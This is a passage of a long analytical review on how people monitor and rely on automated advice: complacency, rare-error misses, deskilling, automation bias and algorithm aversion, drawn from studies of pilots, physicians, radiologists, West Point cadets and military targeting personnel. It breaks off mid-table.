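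After about 20 minutes, people monitoring a routine with steady reliability were much worse at catching its failures than people monitoring one whose reliability changed. When monitoring was their only task, people caught the failures very efficiently in both conditions. They could evidently see the failures, so those with other work to do had most likely stopped looking often enough.

The experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues is weaker evidence about very reliable machines than its fame suggests. Even the better routine missed one malfunction in eight, so software whose plans are right 97 percent of the time is well outside the range they tested. Some of the people with a steady routine had one that missed almost half the malfunctions, so its steadiness may have lulled them more than its quality did. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload,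 Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe the research on driving as mixed, though they note that some studies found drivers looking away from the road much more when the car was partly driving itself.

### Errors that hardly ever occur

Even a person who looks at every case can miss an error because errors are rare. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to search cluttered pictures for a tool, roughly as an airport screener searches a bag for a knife. People missed 7 percent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16 percent when one in ten did, and 30 percent when only one in a hundred did.

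Experts make the same mistake. Wolfe's team tested radiologists at a Boston hospital with a set of 100 mammogram cases, half of them with cancer. The radiologists missed 12 percent of the cancers when they read the whole set in one sitting, but 30 percent when the same cases came up in their ordinary clinical work (WBUR, 2011). In ordinary screening, only three or four women in 1,000 have cancer (Wolfe, 2016, *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*). Neither figure shows how many cancers these radiologists usually miss, because the set contained many difficult cases. But that difficulty can't explain the gap, because the cases were the same both times.

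Players of a mobile game about airport screening found 92 percent of the forbidden items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

The effect doesn't appear in every experiment. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses for rarer targets, even among novices, perhaps because the task was fairly easy. Some misses are just hasty answers. People caught mistakes they had just made when experimenters let them correct their last response. Still, *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, from January 2026, calls the effect stubborn and says that airport screeners and drivers show it too.

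Part of the effect may be sensible. Suppose a faint warning sign appears in 30 percent of bad plans and 3 percent of good ones. If half of all plans are bad, a plan with the sign is bad 91 percent of the time, and the checker should object. If only 3 percent of plans are bad, a plan with the sign is bad only 24 percent of the time. A checker who wants to be right as often as possible should then accept it, and will miss some bad plans even while paying full attention. But accepting it is the wrong choice if letting a bad plan through is more than about three times as harmful as questioning a good one, as it probably is for an airstrike.

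Complacency is not a reason to prefer a less reliable machine. Suppose a software update cuts a machine's errors from 300 to 30 in every 10,000 plans, but also causes the checker's miss rate to rise from 12 to 30 percent. The number of errors that get past the checker still falls from 36 to 9. A forecast that assumed a constant miss rate of 12 percent would have put the number at about 4.

### The ironies of automation

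Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote about chemical plants, power stations and aircraft. Designers automate a process because they think the operator is unreliable, then leave the operator the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate. The operator must also watch the automation and take over if it fails. Bainbridge called the results ironies because they are the opposite of what the designers wanted.

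Operators who only watch a machine stop practising the skills they need to take over from it. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new setting, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. After months of only watching, the experienced operator may perform like the beginner. Yet a takeover usually happens because something unusual has gone wrong, so the operator then needs more skill than average.

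The operator also lacks a clear sense of the current situation. Bainbridge observed that people who ran a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to learn what the process was doing. Someone who suddenly takes over from a machine doesn't get that time. If the planning software fails at 3 a.m., the battle manager has to write a plan for the first time in months and may not know which tankers are already committed.

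Automation can also hide the early signs of a failure. A controller that keeps compensating for a leak will hold the readings steady until it no longer can, and by then the problem may be beyond anyone's control. Having people write down the readings is an obvious way to keep them alert, but it often fails because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

Monitoring has a deeper problem when the machine was installed because it decides better than people. The operator can't check in real time whether the machine is following its rules correctly, since it is faster and considers more factors. Bainbridge thought the operator could judge only whether a decision looked acceptable, and asked how they could do even that if human judgement wasn't good enough for the task. The argument is strongest when the checker has only the machine's information. But the battle manager who knows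 about a leaking tanker can recognise a bad plan without being a better planner than the software.

Bainbridge also worried that the operators of the early 1980s were relying on skills they had learned by running plants by hand, and that the next generation would never acquire those skills. The most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, might therefore need the most spending on operator training.

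### Whether doctors lose skill

The best-known recent evidence on skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors who had begun using such a system performed without it. Four Polish centres introduced AI in late 2021 and then randomly assigned colonoscopies to be done with or without it, as Reiss reports in *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after, 1,443 in total.

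Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of these colonoscopies before the introduction and in 22.4 percent afterwards. The fall of 6 percentage points has a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5, according to the HMP Global Learning Network, and it remained when the researchers allowed for patients' age and sex.

Random assignment began only after AI arrived, so it can't rule out other differences between the two periods. Patients in the later period may have had fewer adenomas to find, or the doctors may have been more rushed, since the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 before AI to 1,382 after, counting those done with and without it. This is a serious possibility because even with AI, doctors in the later period found adenomas in only 25.3 percent of colonoscopies, compared with 28.4 percent before AI arrived. Either the doctors had lost more ability than AI could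 make up for, or something else had lowered detection in both groups.

Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose the skill of recognizing an adenoma. They may have become used to waiting for a mark on the screen and searched less thoroughly when there wasn't one. They could perhaps reverse that change of habit faster than a loss of skill, but the study can't distinguish between the two.

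More recent evidence is reassuring. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial published in February 2026, interprets a study by Okumura and colleagues as a sign that doctors who use detection software for a long time learn from it. Both this and the Polish result could be right, since different software and ways of using it could have different effects. A stronger study would randomly assign the doctors themselves to work with or without AI for a year and then test everyone without it. It should include trainees, because Bainbridge worried that the next generation would never learn to work alone, and the Polish doctors had learned before the AI arrived.

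### Better on ordinary days, worse after a breakdown

Bainbridge argued mostly from examples. In 2014 Onnasch and colleagues pooled 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. Within each experiment they ranked the versions from least to most automated. For example, a system that diagnoses a fault ranks below one that also chooses the repair. They calculated a rank correlation, which is 1 if performance always improves as automation increases, −1 if it always gets worse and 0 if there is no pattern.

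| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| **Performance while the automation worked** | 16 | 0.51 |
| **Performance by hand after it broke down** | 9 | −0.34 |
| **Awareness of the situation** | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation therefore tended to improve performance in routine operation and worsen it when people suddenly had to do the job themselves. The correlations measure how consistent this pattern was, not how large the losses were, so a designer can't judge from them whether the routine gains justify the losses.

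Whether automation helps overall depends on how often it fails and how much harm follows. Suppose it adds 10 points to performance on normal nights and takes away 40 on nights when it fails. It is then better overall if it fails on fewer than one night in five. If a point lost during a failure does ten times as much damage as a point lost on a normal night, the limit drops to about one night in 40.

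The researchers also concluded that the danger is greatest when automation goes from analysing information to choosing an action. In the experiments that compared the two, this change had a correlation of −0.90 with performance after a breakdown. That figure is weak evidence about planning software, which does choose actions, because it is the average of only two experiments, both by members of the team that did the meta-analysis. The conclusion is still reasonable, since someone who makes the choices has to keep up with the situation.

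Fourteen of the 18 experiments used students as participants, and only three used experts in realistic simulations. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such data can predict performance in any reasonably complex system. They argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, and that researchers should study people working in complex systems and derive principles from what they observe. Their objection applies equally to using the laboratory results to declare a particular arrangement safe.

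### How often a person should look

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 to the word "complacency" because it implies that someone did something wrong. In a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, they write that to call behaviour complacent "is to blame the operator for failure to detect signals". Attention is limited, and a person who never looked away from a reliable machine would neglect everything else. They therefore argued that researchers should first work out how often an ideal observer would look, and call people complacent only if they look less often than that.

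A simple model shows what this involves. Suppose a battle manager checks the fuel totals every T hours, and a fault continues until the next check. Each check costs k, faults begin at a rate of λ per hour, and an unnoticed fault does harm C per hour. On average a fault runs for T/2 hours before the battle manager finds it, so the total cost per hour is:

> k/T + λCT/2

The first part is the cost of looking and the second is the harm from faults. The total is lowest when:

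> T = √(2k/λC)

Suppose a check takes one minute of attention, a fault begins once every 100 hours, and each hour of an unnoticed fault is as bad as losing 200 minutes of attention. The battle manager should then check once an hour. If the software improves so that a fault begins only once every 400 hours, the battle manager should check every two hours, and will take an hour on average to notice each fault instead of half an hour. An experimenter who measured only reaction time would see slower reactions and might call this complacency, although the battle manager is checking as often as they should.

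Someone who checked the improved software only every four hours would be complacent, and total costs would be 25 percent higher than necessary. Costs would be just as high if they kept checking every hour, which is too often.

The best interval between checks depends heavily on what a model assumes. This one assumes that a fault stays visible until someone finds it, as a low fuel total would, but a double jump of Mackworth's pointer lasts only a moment, and anyone looking away misses it. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculated the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation with one automated task, and found that the best division was the same however reliable the automation was. Applied to earlier data, its model showed that people with constantly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than they could have. But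 they became more efficient with time, whereas growing complacency should have made them less efficient.

To test complacency fairly, researchers should decide before anyone takes part how often participants ought to check the machine, based on how often it fails, how much harm the failures do and how valuable the participants' other work is. Participants need the same information, or they can't be expected to balance checking against that work. Researchers should record where people look, for example with an eye tracker, because a person can look straight at a rare fault and still miss it. They should also score the other tasks, since someone who catches every fault by neglecting those tasks hasn't done the job well. And they need a comparison group that looks for the same faults without automation, to show how many faults people miss even without it.

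Such a test is hard to run when failures are realistically rare. If a fault occurs once every 100 hours, only about 2 percent of two-hour sessions will contain one. Researchers can plant a single fault in each session, but then each participant provides only one hit or miss. They would need about 80 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference as large as the one between the radiologists' miss rates of 12 and 30 percent. Adding faults to each session would reduce the number of people needed, but it would also make the machine less reliable and give participants a good reason to watch it more closely.

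## Automation bias and its opposite, algorithm aversion

A battle manager who checks the software on time can still accept a bad recommendation or reject a good one. Researchers mostly study these mistakes separately, so people seem too trusting of software in some papers and too distrustful in others.

### Experiments in simulated cockpits

In 1992 the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues simulated an engine fire for pilots. Some used an automated checklist with an instruction to shut down the engine that wasn't burning, and 75 percent of them did so, even though other instruments contradicted it. With a traditional checklist, 25 percent shut down the wrong engine, according to *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026). Some pilots would evidently have made the mistake anyway, so the automation explains about two-thirds of the errors in the automated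 group.

Mosier, Linda Skitka and Mark Burdick then used a desktop flight simulation to compare people with and without an automated aid on the same events. Skitka, in *Automation*, describes a version with 80 students. Each student flew eight flights of about eight minutes, using a joystick to follow a moving target and pressing buttons when the aircraft passed a marker on a map or a gauge went into the red. Half the students also had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers warned this half that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map never were.

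Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| **Missed events, of the 6 the aid didn't announce** | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| **Wrong instructions followed, of 6** | 3.92 | Not applicable |
| **Correct responses to the other 88 events** | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| **Correct responses to all 100 events** | 88.67 | 83.68 |

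Students with the aid missed 41 percent of the events it didn't announce, while students without it missed 3 percent of them. The group with the aid still did better overall, because it helped with the other 88 events. But a student who simply obeyed the aid would have scored 88, and the students who had it scored less than a point higher, even though their gauges were never wrong.

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, ran similar tests with airline pilots. Making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. But pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, though they may just have been more careful people. When the pilots later described their decisions, they tended to "remember" signs that they would have expected but that hadn't been there. For example, a pilot who shut down a healthy engine might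 sincerely recall a warning light that never came on. Investigators should therefore use a log or an eye tracker to find out what a checker looked at, rather than rely on the checker's memory.

### Why people follow wrong advice

In 2010 Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed studies from aviation, medicine and the military and argued that complacency and automation bias are closely related. They thought both come from how people divide their attention, which people do badly when they trust the machine too much. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) describes this work and a 2012 review by Goddard and colleagues, which covered mainly clinical software and documented how often automation bias occurs and what makes it more or less likely.

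Jovchevski and colleagues report a later experiment in which final-year medical students wrote prescriptions on a simulated system. On simple cases, wrong advice increased omission errors by 33.3 percent and commission errors by 65.8 percent compared with no advice. Researchers have proposed four main causes for errors like these, and each leads to different predictions.

People may use the machine's answer as a mental shortcut to save the effort of looking for themselves. If so, they should stop following bad advice once they see evidence against it. Skitka asked 70 students to imagine flying an aircraft whose computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed the other one failing. Told how reliable each source was, the students chose which engine to turn off. They nearly always followed the more reliable source and showed no overall preference for the computer. This suggests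 that students in the flight simulation followed wrong instructions because they hadn't checked the gauges, although a written problem that states how reliable each source is is much easier than making the decision in a cockpit.

The shortcut explanation also predicts more errors when checking takes work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. They were also less likely to correct them if they viewed AI favourably, which fits better with excess trust.

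People who trust a machine too much can be expected to follow it even after seeing evidence against it. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), Rosbach and colleagues had 28 pathology experts estimate the share of tumour cells in images, first alone and then with AI advice. In 67 of 560 cases, the experts switched from their own judgement of whether the share was above 25 percent to the AI's. Of these switches, 29 corrected an error and 38 introduced one. The experts had already formed their own opinions, so a failure to look at the images can't fully explain why they followed the AI.

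Other evidence counts against the trust explanation. Skitka's students followed most of the aid's wrong instructions even though they underestimated its accuracy, which they put at about 82 percent when it was 94 percent. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, physicians gave more doses of a drug to patients whom an AI had wrongly classified as highly sensitive, regardless of how reliable they thought the AI was. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about as much when they thought it came from a human expert as when they thought it came from an AI. Some apparent trust in machines may therefore be deference to advice in general.

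One explanation for automation bias is divided attention. If so, errors should increase when people are busy and largely disappear when they have only one task. The flight-simulation experiment on complacency found this pattern for missed malfunctions. But a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera found automation bias in single tasks too, such as reading heart traces. Time pressure also didn't make the pathologists in Rosbach's study follow wrong advice more often, although when they did follow it, their estimates were further off than without time pressure.

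**Shared responsibility.** People often work less hard when someone else shares the job, and they may treat a machine as that someone. Skitka's students made more errors if they thought the aid had taken over responsibility for watching the gauges. If shared responsibility is the cause, adding a second person may not help, because it gives everyone another colleague to rely on. Skitka tested this with 144 students who flew alone or in pairs, and the pairs made about as many errors as the individuals. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the co-pilots also had 75 multiplication problems to work through and may just have been busy.

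The same experiment compared ways of preventing errors. Neither telling students that they must verify every instruction nor adding the word "Verify" to each one had a clear effect. Explaining the two typical errors reduced the number of wrong instructions students followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but they missed just as many unannounced events. A warning about bad advice may help people question the advice they receive, but it is less useful when the system gives none.

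All four causes probably contribute, in proportions that vary with the error. Inattention is the natural explanation when someone misses an event that nobody announced, but it doesn't explain why a pathologist would give up a correct estimate.

### What is wrong with deferring to a machine

Jovchevski and colleagues base a moral argument on their distinction between weak and strong automation bias. In the weak form, a person follows the machine without looking at contrary evidence that is readily available. They regard this as a kind of negligence. In the strong form, the person has seen the evidence and follows the machine anyway, treating its judgement as more authoritative than their own.

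They argue that strong automation bias interferes with a person's autonomy. Someone who follows advice despite thinking the evidence shows it is wrong is acting on beliefs they could easily recognise as inconsistent. A habit of deferring may also weaken people's ability to revise their beliefs. They think the strongest argument is that a workplace that cultivates excessive trust makes it harder for people to see themselves as legitimate decision-makers at all. They also think people in high-stakes jobs have a duty to exercise their own judgement.

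Jovchevski and colleagues accept that deferring to a machine can be rational where it reliably and significantly outperforms people on a task that people can't verify in a reasonable time. They also don't count errors as automation bias when an unreasonable workload makes checking impossible. But they deny that deferring is justified just because someone lacks confidence in their own judgment. In their example, a loan officer thinks an applicant with an irregular income is probably creditworthy, though without much confidence. An AI rates the applicant as high-risk. The officer knows that the AI's data contain too few people with this kind of income, but follows its rating because the AI has usually been right.

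The loan officer's mistake is a convincing example of automation bias because there was a specific reason to doubt the AI in that case, as in Meehl's broken-leg example. The pathologists are a less convincing example, though Jovchevski and colleagues also cite them as showing strong automation bias. Nothing shows that the pathologists had a special reason to distrust the 38 suggestions that misled them, and the same willingness to defer led them to correct 29 other judgements. The difference between 38 and 29 could easily be chance. If a machine is generally the better judge, the moral complaint seems to apply mainly to people who ignore a reason for doubt that they have.

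### Radiologists and physicians given wrong advice

Experience offers some protection against wrong advice, but not much. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and rate them on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. The radiologists believed that an AI had suggested a rating for each one. In fact the researchers had chosen the suggestions, making all of the first ten correct to build trust and 12 of the next 40 wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the results:

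| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Inexperienced** | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| **Moderately experienced** | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| **Very experienced** | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These falls overstate the harm from wrong advice because they also include the help from right advice. If a radiologist rates 80 percent of the images correctly with right advice, 60 percent alone and 20 percent with wrong advice, the wrong advice has lowered the score by 40 points, not 60. The radiologists also knew that no patient depended on their answers. But the suggestions were wrong 30 percent of the time, which should have made the radiologists more suspicious than a good commercial product would.

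A system's failure to flag a problem can do similar damage. In a small eye-tracking study, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI missed, their median detection rate fell from 71 percent without AI to 39 percent with it.

Language models add a fluent explanation to their advice, which a physician may find harder to dismiss than a number. *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, in NEJM Clinician, describes a trial in which 44 physicians worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT. About 70 percent did. For half the physicians, the researchers had put serious errors into the suggestions for three of the cases, and this group reasoned significantly less well. All 44 had completed a 20-hour course on using AI, which evidently didn't fully protect them from the errors. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show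 whether the course helped.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested a remedy on 72 physicians with similar training, again with errors in the advice for three of six cases. Half of them saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test, along with a green, amber or red signal for each case. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9. The paper describes the signals as a nudge, but the signals also gave the physicians new evidence, because they reflected three other language models' ratings of the advice. The group may have done better because they thought harder or because they had a second opinion.

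### People who abandon a better forecaster

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) reported the best-known experiments on algorithm aversion. They asked people to choose between a statistical model's forecasts and a person's, and paid them for the accuracy of the forecasts they chose. People who had first watched the model at work, and so had seen it make mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it do better than the human forecaster.

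A machine's mistake is a reason to trust it less, but how much less depends on its record. Laplace's rule, a simple way to estimate reliability, calculates the share of successes after adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. Software that has produced 970 good plans and 30 bad ones has an estimated reliability of 96.9 percent, and another bad plan lowers it to 96.8 percent. New software with five good plans and no bad ones starts at 86 percent, and one bad plan lowers it to 75 percent. After these mistakes, a battle manager who is right 80 percent of the time would do better to stop following the new software but keep following the old.

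Dietvorst and colleagues' remedy, letting people adjust the model's forecasts slightly, does little harm if the adjustments are tightly limited. Suppose a model's fuel forecasts are off by 10 tonnes on average and a person's by 15. If the person can change the model's forecasts by at most 2 tonnes, the average error can't exceed 12, which is better than the person's forecasts. But the limit also prevents someone who knows about a 5-tonne leak from correcting for all of it.

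Algorithm aversion appears in 75 percent of studies of algorithmic advice and is strongest among people with high expertise, according to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026). Other studies find the opposite, called algorithm appreciation, especially among people who aren't experts in the subject. *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo* concludes that resistance to AI advice is neither universal nor stable. It varies with the task, for instance, and people react differently to an algorithm's mistakes when they are shown that it can learn.

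Explaining an automated aid's mistakes can restore too much trust in it. In a 2002 study by Dzindolet and colleagues, people trusted an aid more after hearing why it might err, even though they knew it had made twice as many errors as they had.

People's stated trust in AI is also a poor guide to whether they follow its advice. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study with mostly nurses, participants reported less trust in the wrong recommendations but still accepted half of them. Asking staff whether they trust a system therefore can't replace recording which recommendations they accept. The paper contrasts its participants with 223 dermatologists in an earlier study, who relied little on AI.

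### Measuring reliance fairly

A fair measure needs both the share of wrong advice that people follow (the miss rate) and the share of right advice that they reject (the false-alarm rate). The result also depends on the denominator. Rosbach and colleagues put automation bias among their pathologists at about 7 percent, because the pathologists gave up a correct judgement after wrong advice in 38 of 560 cases. But the 560 include cases where the advice was right and couldn't mislead anyone. If the advice had been wrong in 140 of them, the rate would have been 27 percent of the cases with wrong advice, including any where the advice confirmed a mistake the pathologist had already made.

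Even when a machine is wrong, a person who agrees with it hasn't necessarily relied on it, because people can make the same mistake on their own. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians who saw a wrong diagnosis from the AI gave a matching one in 29 of 51 consultations, or 57 percent. In another group, the AI made its suggestions in the background, where the physicians couldn't see them, and their diagnoses still matched its wrong ones in 19 of 47 consultations, or 40 percent. The difference between the groups could be due to chance. Researchers can also measure this kind of agreement by asking for an answer before showing the advice. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, people's first answers already agreed with the AI in 26 percent of the cases where it was wrong.

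The last step is to compare people with the best policy they could have followed, given what they knew. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) provides data for this comparison. Forty-six physicians answered multiple-choice questions about skin disease, then saw an AI assistant's answer with its sources and could change their own answers. They also judged whether any source supported the assistant's answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent.

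Only cases where either the physician or the assistant was right at first, but not both, can show whether switching was wise.

| Physician's view of the sources | Assistant right, physician wrong | Physicians who switched | Assistant wrong, physician right | Physicians who switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **At least one supports the answer** | 121 | 93 | 23 | 15 |
| **None supports it** | 50 | 17 | 25 | 2 |
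| **Total** | 171 | 110 | 48 | 17 |

Chanda and colleagues emphasise, as a key safety risk, the 15 cases out of 23 in which physicians gave up a right answer because a source seemed to support the assistant's wrong one. Those 23 cases were among 144 in which a source seemed to support the assistant and only one of the two, physician or assistant, was right. The assistant was right in the other 121. A physician who switched to the assistant's answer in all 144 would have been wrong 23 times without being biased, because nothing in the table distinguishes those 23 cases from the rest.

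The physicians accepted 64 percent of the right advice in the table and resisted 65 percent of the wrong advice. These rates are similar, but right advice was much more common, so the physicians rejected 61 right answers and accepted only 17 wrong ones. Even when no source seemed to support the assistant's answer, the assistant was right twice as often as the physician. A physician judging by the sources alone would therefore have done best to switch to the assistant's answer every time. The counts imply that this would have given 87.5 percent accuracy, about 5 points more than the physicians achieved.

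The physicians couldn't have known this in advance, and the assistant may do worse with real patients than on published test questions. They also had medical knowledge that the table leaves out, which might have helped them decide when to reject the assistant's advice. Despite the paper's title, most of their avoidable errors came from rejecting good advice.

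## Experiments with soldiers and cadets

Most of the evidence on how people use a machine's advice comes from students, physicians and pilots. Soldiers might follow it more than these groups do, because soldiers train to act fast and follow procedures, or less, because a mistake could kill someone. Few experiments have tested this directly, and several of those used cadets who had not yet commanded anyone.

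### Friendly or enemy aircraft

In the largest experiment, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed 9,000 adults from the general public in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants did a simple military task in which they looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each one belonged to their own country's military or to an enemy's. They could tell from the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail.

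Participants began with five untimed practice pictures and received feedback after each answer. They then had 7 or 10 seconds for each of ten test pictures, in which some of the features were partly or completely hidden. After giving a first answer, they usually received advice from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. The advice came with a note that its source either had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested and trained. In about one round in nine they received no advice, and their first answer stood.

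The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right, so whatever its source, it was wrong about half the time, no better than a coin toss. Participants had no easy way to find this out.

The researchers also scored each person's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it. People with the lowest combined scores changed their answer after AI advice about 20 percent of the time. The rate was 25 percent for people in the middle and 16 percent for those at the top. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their knowledge. In their account, beginners are wary of AI, people with some knowledge trust it too much, and people with a lot of knowledge rely on it about as much as they should.

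The curve only weakly supports that account because it counts every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong. By this measure, the most knowledgeable people were even more reluctant to change their answers than the beginners, so it is unclear why only the beginners should count as averse. There were also very few highly knowledgeable people, with only 25 of the 9,000 answering both factual questions about AI correctly.

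Another of their results, on people who had done badly in practice, is more convincing. When AI advice led these people to change an answer, the change was an improvement about half the time for those who knew little about AI and nearly 70 percent of the time for those who knew a lot. Knowledge of AI may therefore help people decide when to change their minds, which matters more than how often they do it.

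How often people changed their answers after AI advice also depended on their skill at the task. Those who got every practice picture right did so 18 percent of the time, compared with over 25 percent for those who got none right. This is sensible, since someone who can recognise the aircraft needs advice less.

### Cadets at West Point

In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point did the same task. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. The comparison used only the easier pictures, where participants could see enough to check the AI's advice.

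| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| **Followed wrong advice, share of all trials compared** | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| **Followed wrong advice, predicted share of trials with wrong advice** | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| **"Rejected" right advice, share of all trials compared** | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The first row understates how often both groups followed wrong advice because its rates, like the 7 percent rate for the pathologists, are shares of all the trials with AI advice, right or wrong. About half of the advice was wrong, so the rates roughly double in the second row, which comes from a statistical model that also adjusts for differences such as age and sex. The cadets still followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public, and a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

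The third row is much harder to interpret. If half of the advice was right, rejecting right advice in 44.4 percent of all trials would mean that cadets turned down almost nine-tenths of the right advice they got, which seems implausible. The study probably counted cadets as following advice only if they changed their answer. A cadet who correctly called an aircraft friendly, heard the AI agree and kept that answer would then count as having rejected right advice.

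Kahn and colleagues conclude that both groups were more likely to reject correct advice than to accept wrong advice, and that cadets were as averse to algorithms as the public was. If the third row includes people who already agreed with the AI, it supports neither conclusion. A better measure would include only people whose first answer was wrong and who then received correct advice.

The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the source of the advice had been extensively tested, while the young people in the public sample made almost no distinction. Whether the advice came from an AI or a human analyst made no significant difference to either group. The cadets' response was reasonable given what they knew, although the "extensively tested" sources were wrong just as often as the others.

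### Whether training explains the difference

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and experience with AI may have made the cadets better at judging when to rely on it, though they say they can't prove this. West Point teaches all its cadets about AI and about making decisions with serious consequences. But the cadets differed from the public in other ways that could explain the result.

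The most important difference is that the cadets were much better than the public at identifying aircraft. During practice, cadets got 77 percent of the pictures right and the public got 52 percent. There were only two possible answers, so guessing would get 50 percent, and many members of the public had probably not learned to do the task at all. Someone who is guessing loses nothing by accepting advice from a well-tested source, but a cadet who can see that the wing tips are the wrong shape has a good reason to reject it. The cadets might therefore have resisted wrong advice simply because they knew the answer.

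The statistical model included practice scores to allow for this, and the difference between the groups remained. The scores didn't predict who would follow wrong advice. But five pictures are a poor measure of skill, because someone who guesses every time has an even chance of getting three or more right. Adjusting for such a rough score can remove only part of any real difference in skill.

In the same model, after controlling for group, people who knew more about AI were no less likely to follow wrong advice. This counts against the idea that the cadets' training protected them by teaching them about AI. Other parts of the training, such as practice in making decisions under pressure, could still have helped.

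Another problem is that the public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after ChatGPT had made many people familiar with AI that states false things fluently. Kahn and colleagues reply that recognising an aircraft doesn't depend on knowledge of technology and that the average person's understanding of AI has probably not changed much. The first point is true, but the experiment measured how people respond to a source described as AI, and that may well have changed. The public sample also came from nine countries, while the cadets were training as US Army officers. Fewer than half of the 529 cadets invited completed the survey.

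The experiment also tested only one kind of error, following wrong advice. Participants couldn't change their answer when no advice arrived, so the researchers couldn't test whether people miss things that a machine doesn't flag. Cadets who are good at resisting wrong advice might be no better than anyone else at noticing a threat the software missed.

Researchers could test the training explanation properly by teaching all the cadets to identify the aircraft equally well, then randomly choosing which of them take a course on AI before the experiment. If the course works, the cadets who took it should follow wrong advice less often without rejecting correct advice more often.

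### Approving strikes on a replica targeting system

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, reports two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a detailed replica of a real decision-support system for targeting. The subject is a practical one for them, since the Israeli military has reportedly used AI systems such as Lavender to recommend targets in Gaza.

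In a study described by Shereshevsky (2026) in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software. The difference was greatest when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage, and giving people more detailed information eliminated it. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias. Shereshevsky stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations, but points out that legal and ethical scholars often assume, without evidence, that people will defer to AI.

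The result is good evidence against the common claim that people trust a recommendation more just because it comes from a machine. But it can't rule out over-reliance, which depends on how accurate the machine is, and a comparison with human analysts doesn't measure that. Suppose strikes are recommended on 100 possible targets, of which only 60 are lawful. An officer approves 80 of the strikes if a human analyst recommends them and 70 if software does. The officer trusts the software less than the analyst but has still approved at least ten unlawful strikes on its advice. Officers may rely too much on both sources and still appear averse to algorithms in a study that only compares the two.

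The finding about explanations has the same problem. According to the study's abstract, quoted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), explanations reduced algorithm aversion and led people to evaluate recommendations more thoughtfully. But approvals can rise for good or bad reasons. In the example, suppose that 50 of the 70 strikes the officer approves on the software's advice are lawful and 20 are unlawful. An explanation then raises the total to 80, the number approved on the human analyst's advice. The ten extra strikes could be lawful or unlawful.

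| | Lawful strikes approved | Unlawful strikes approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Software without explanation** | 50 | 20 | 70 |
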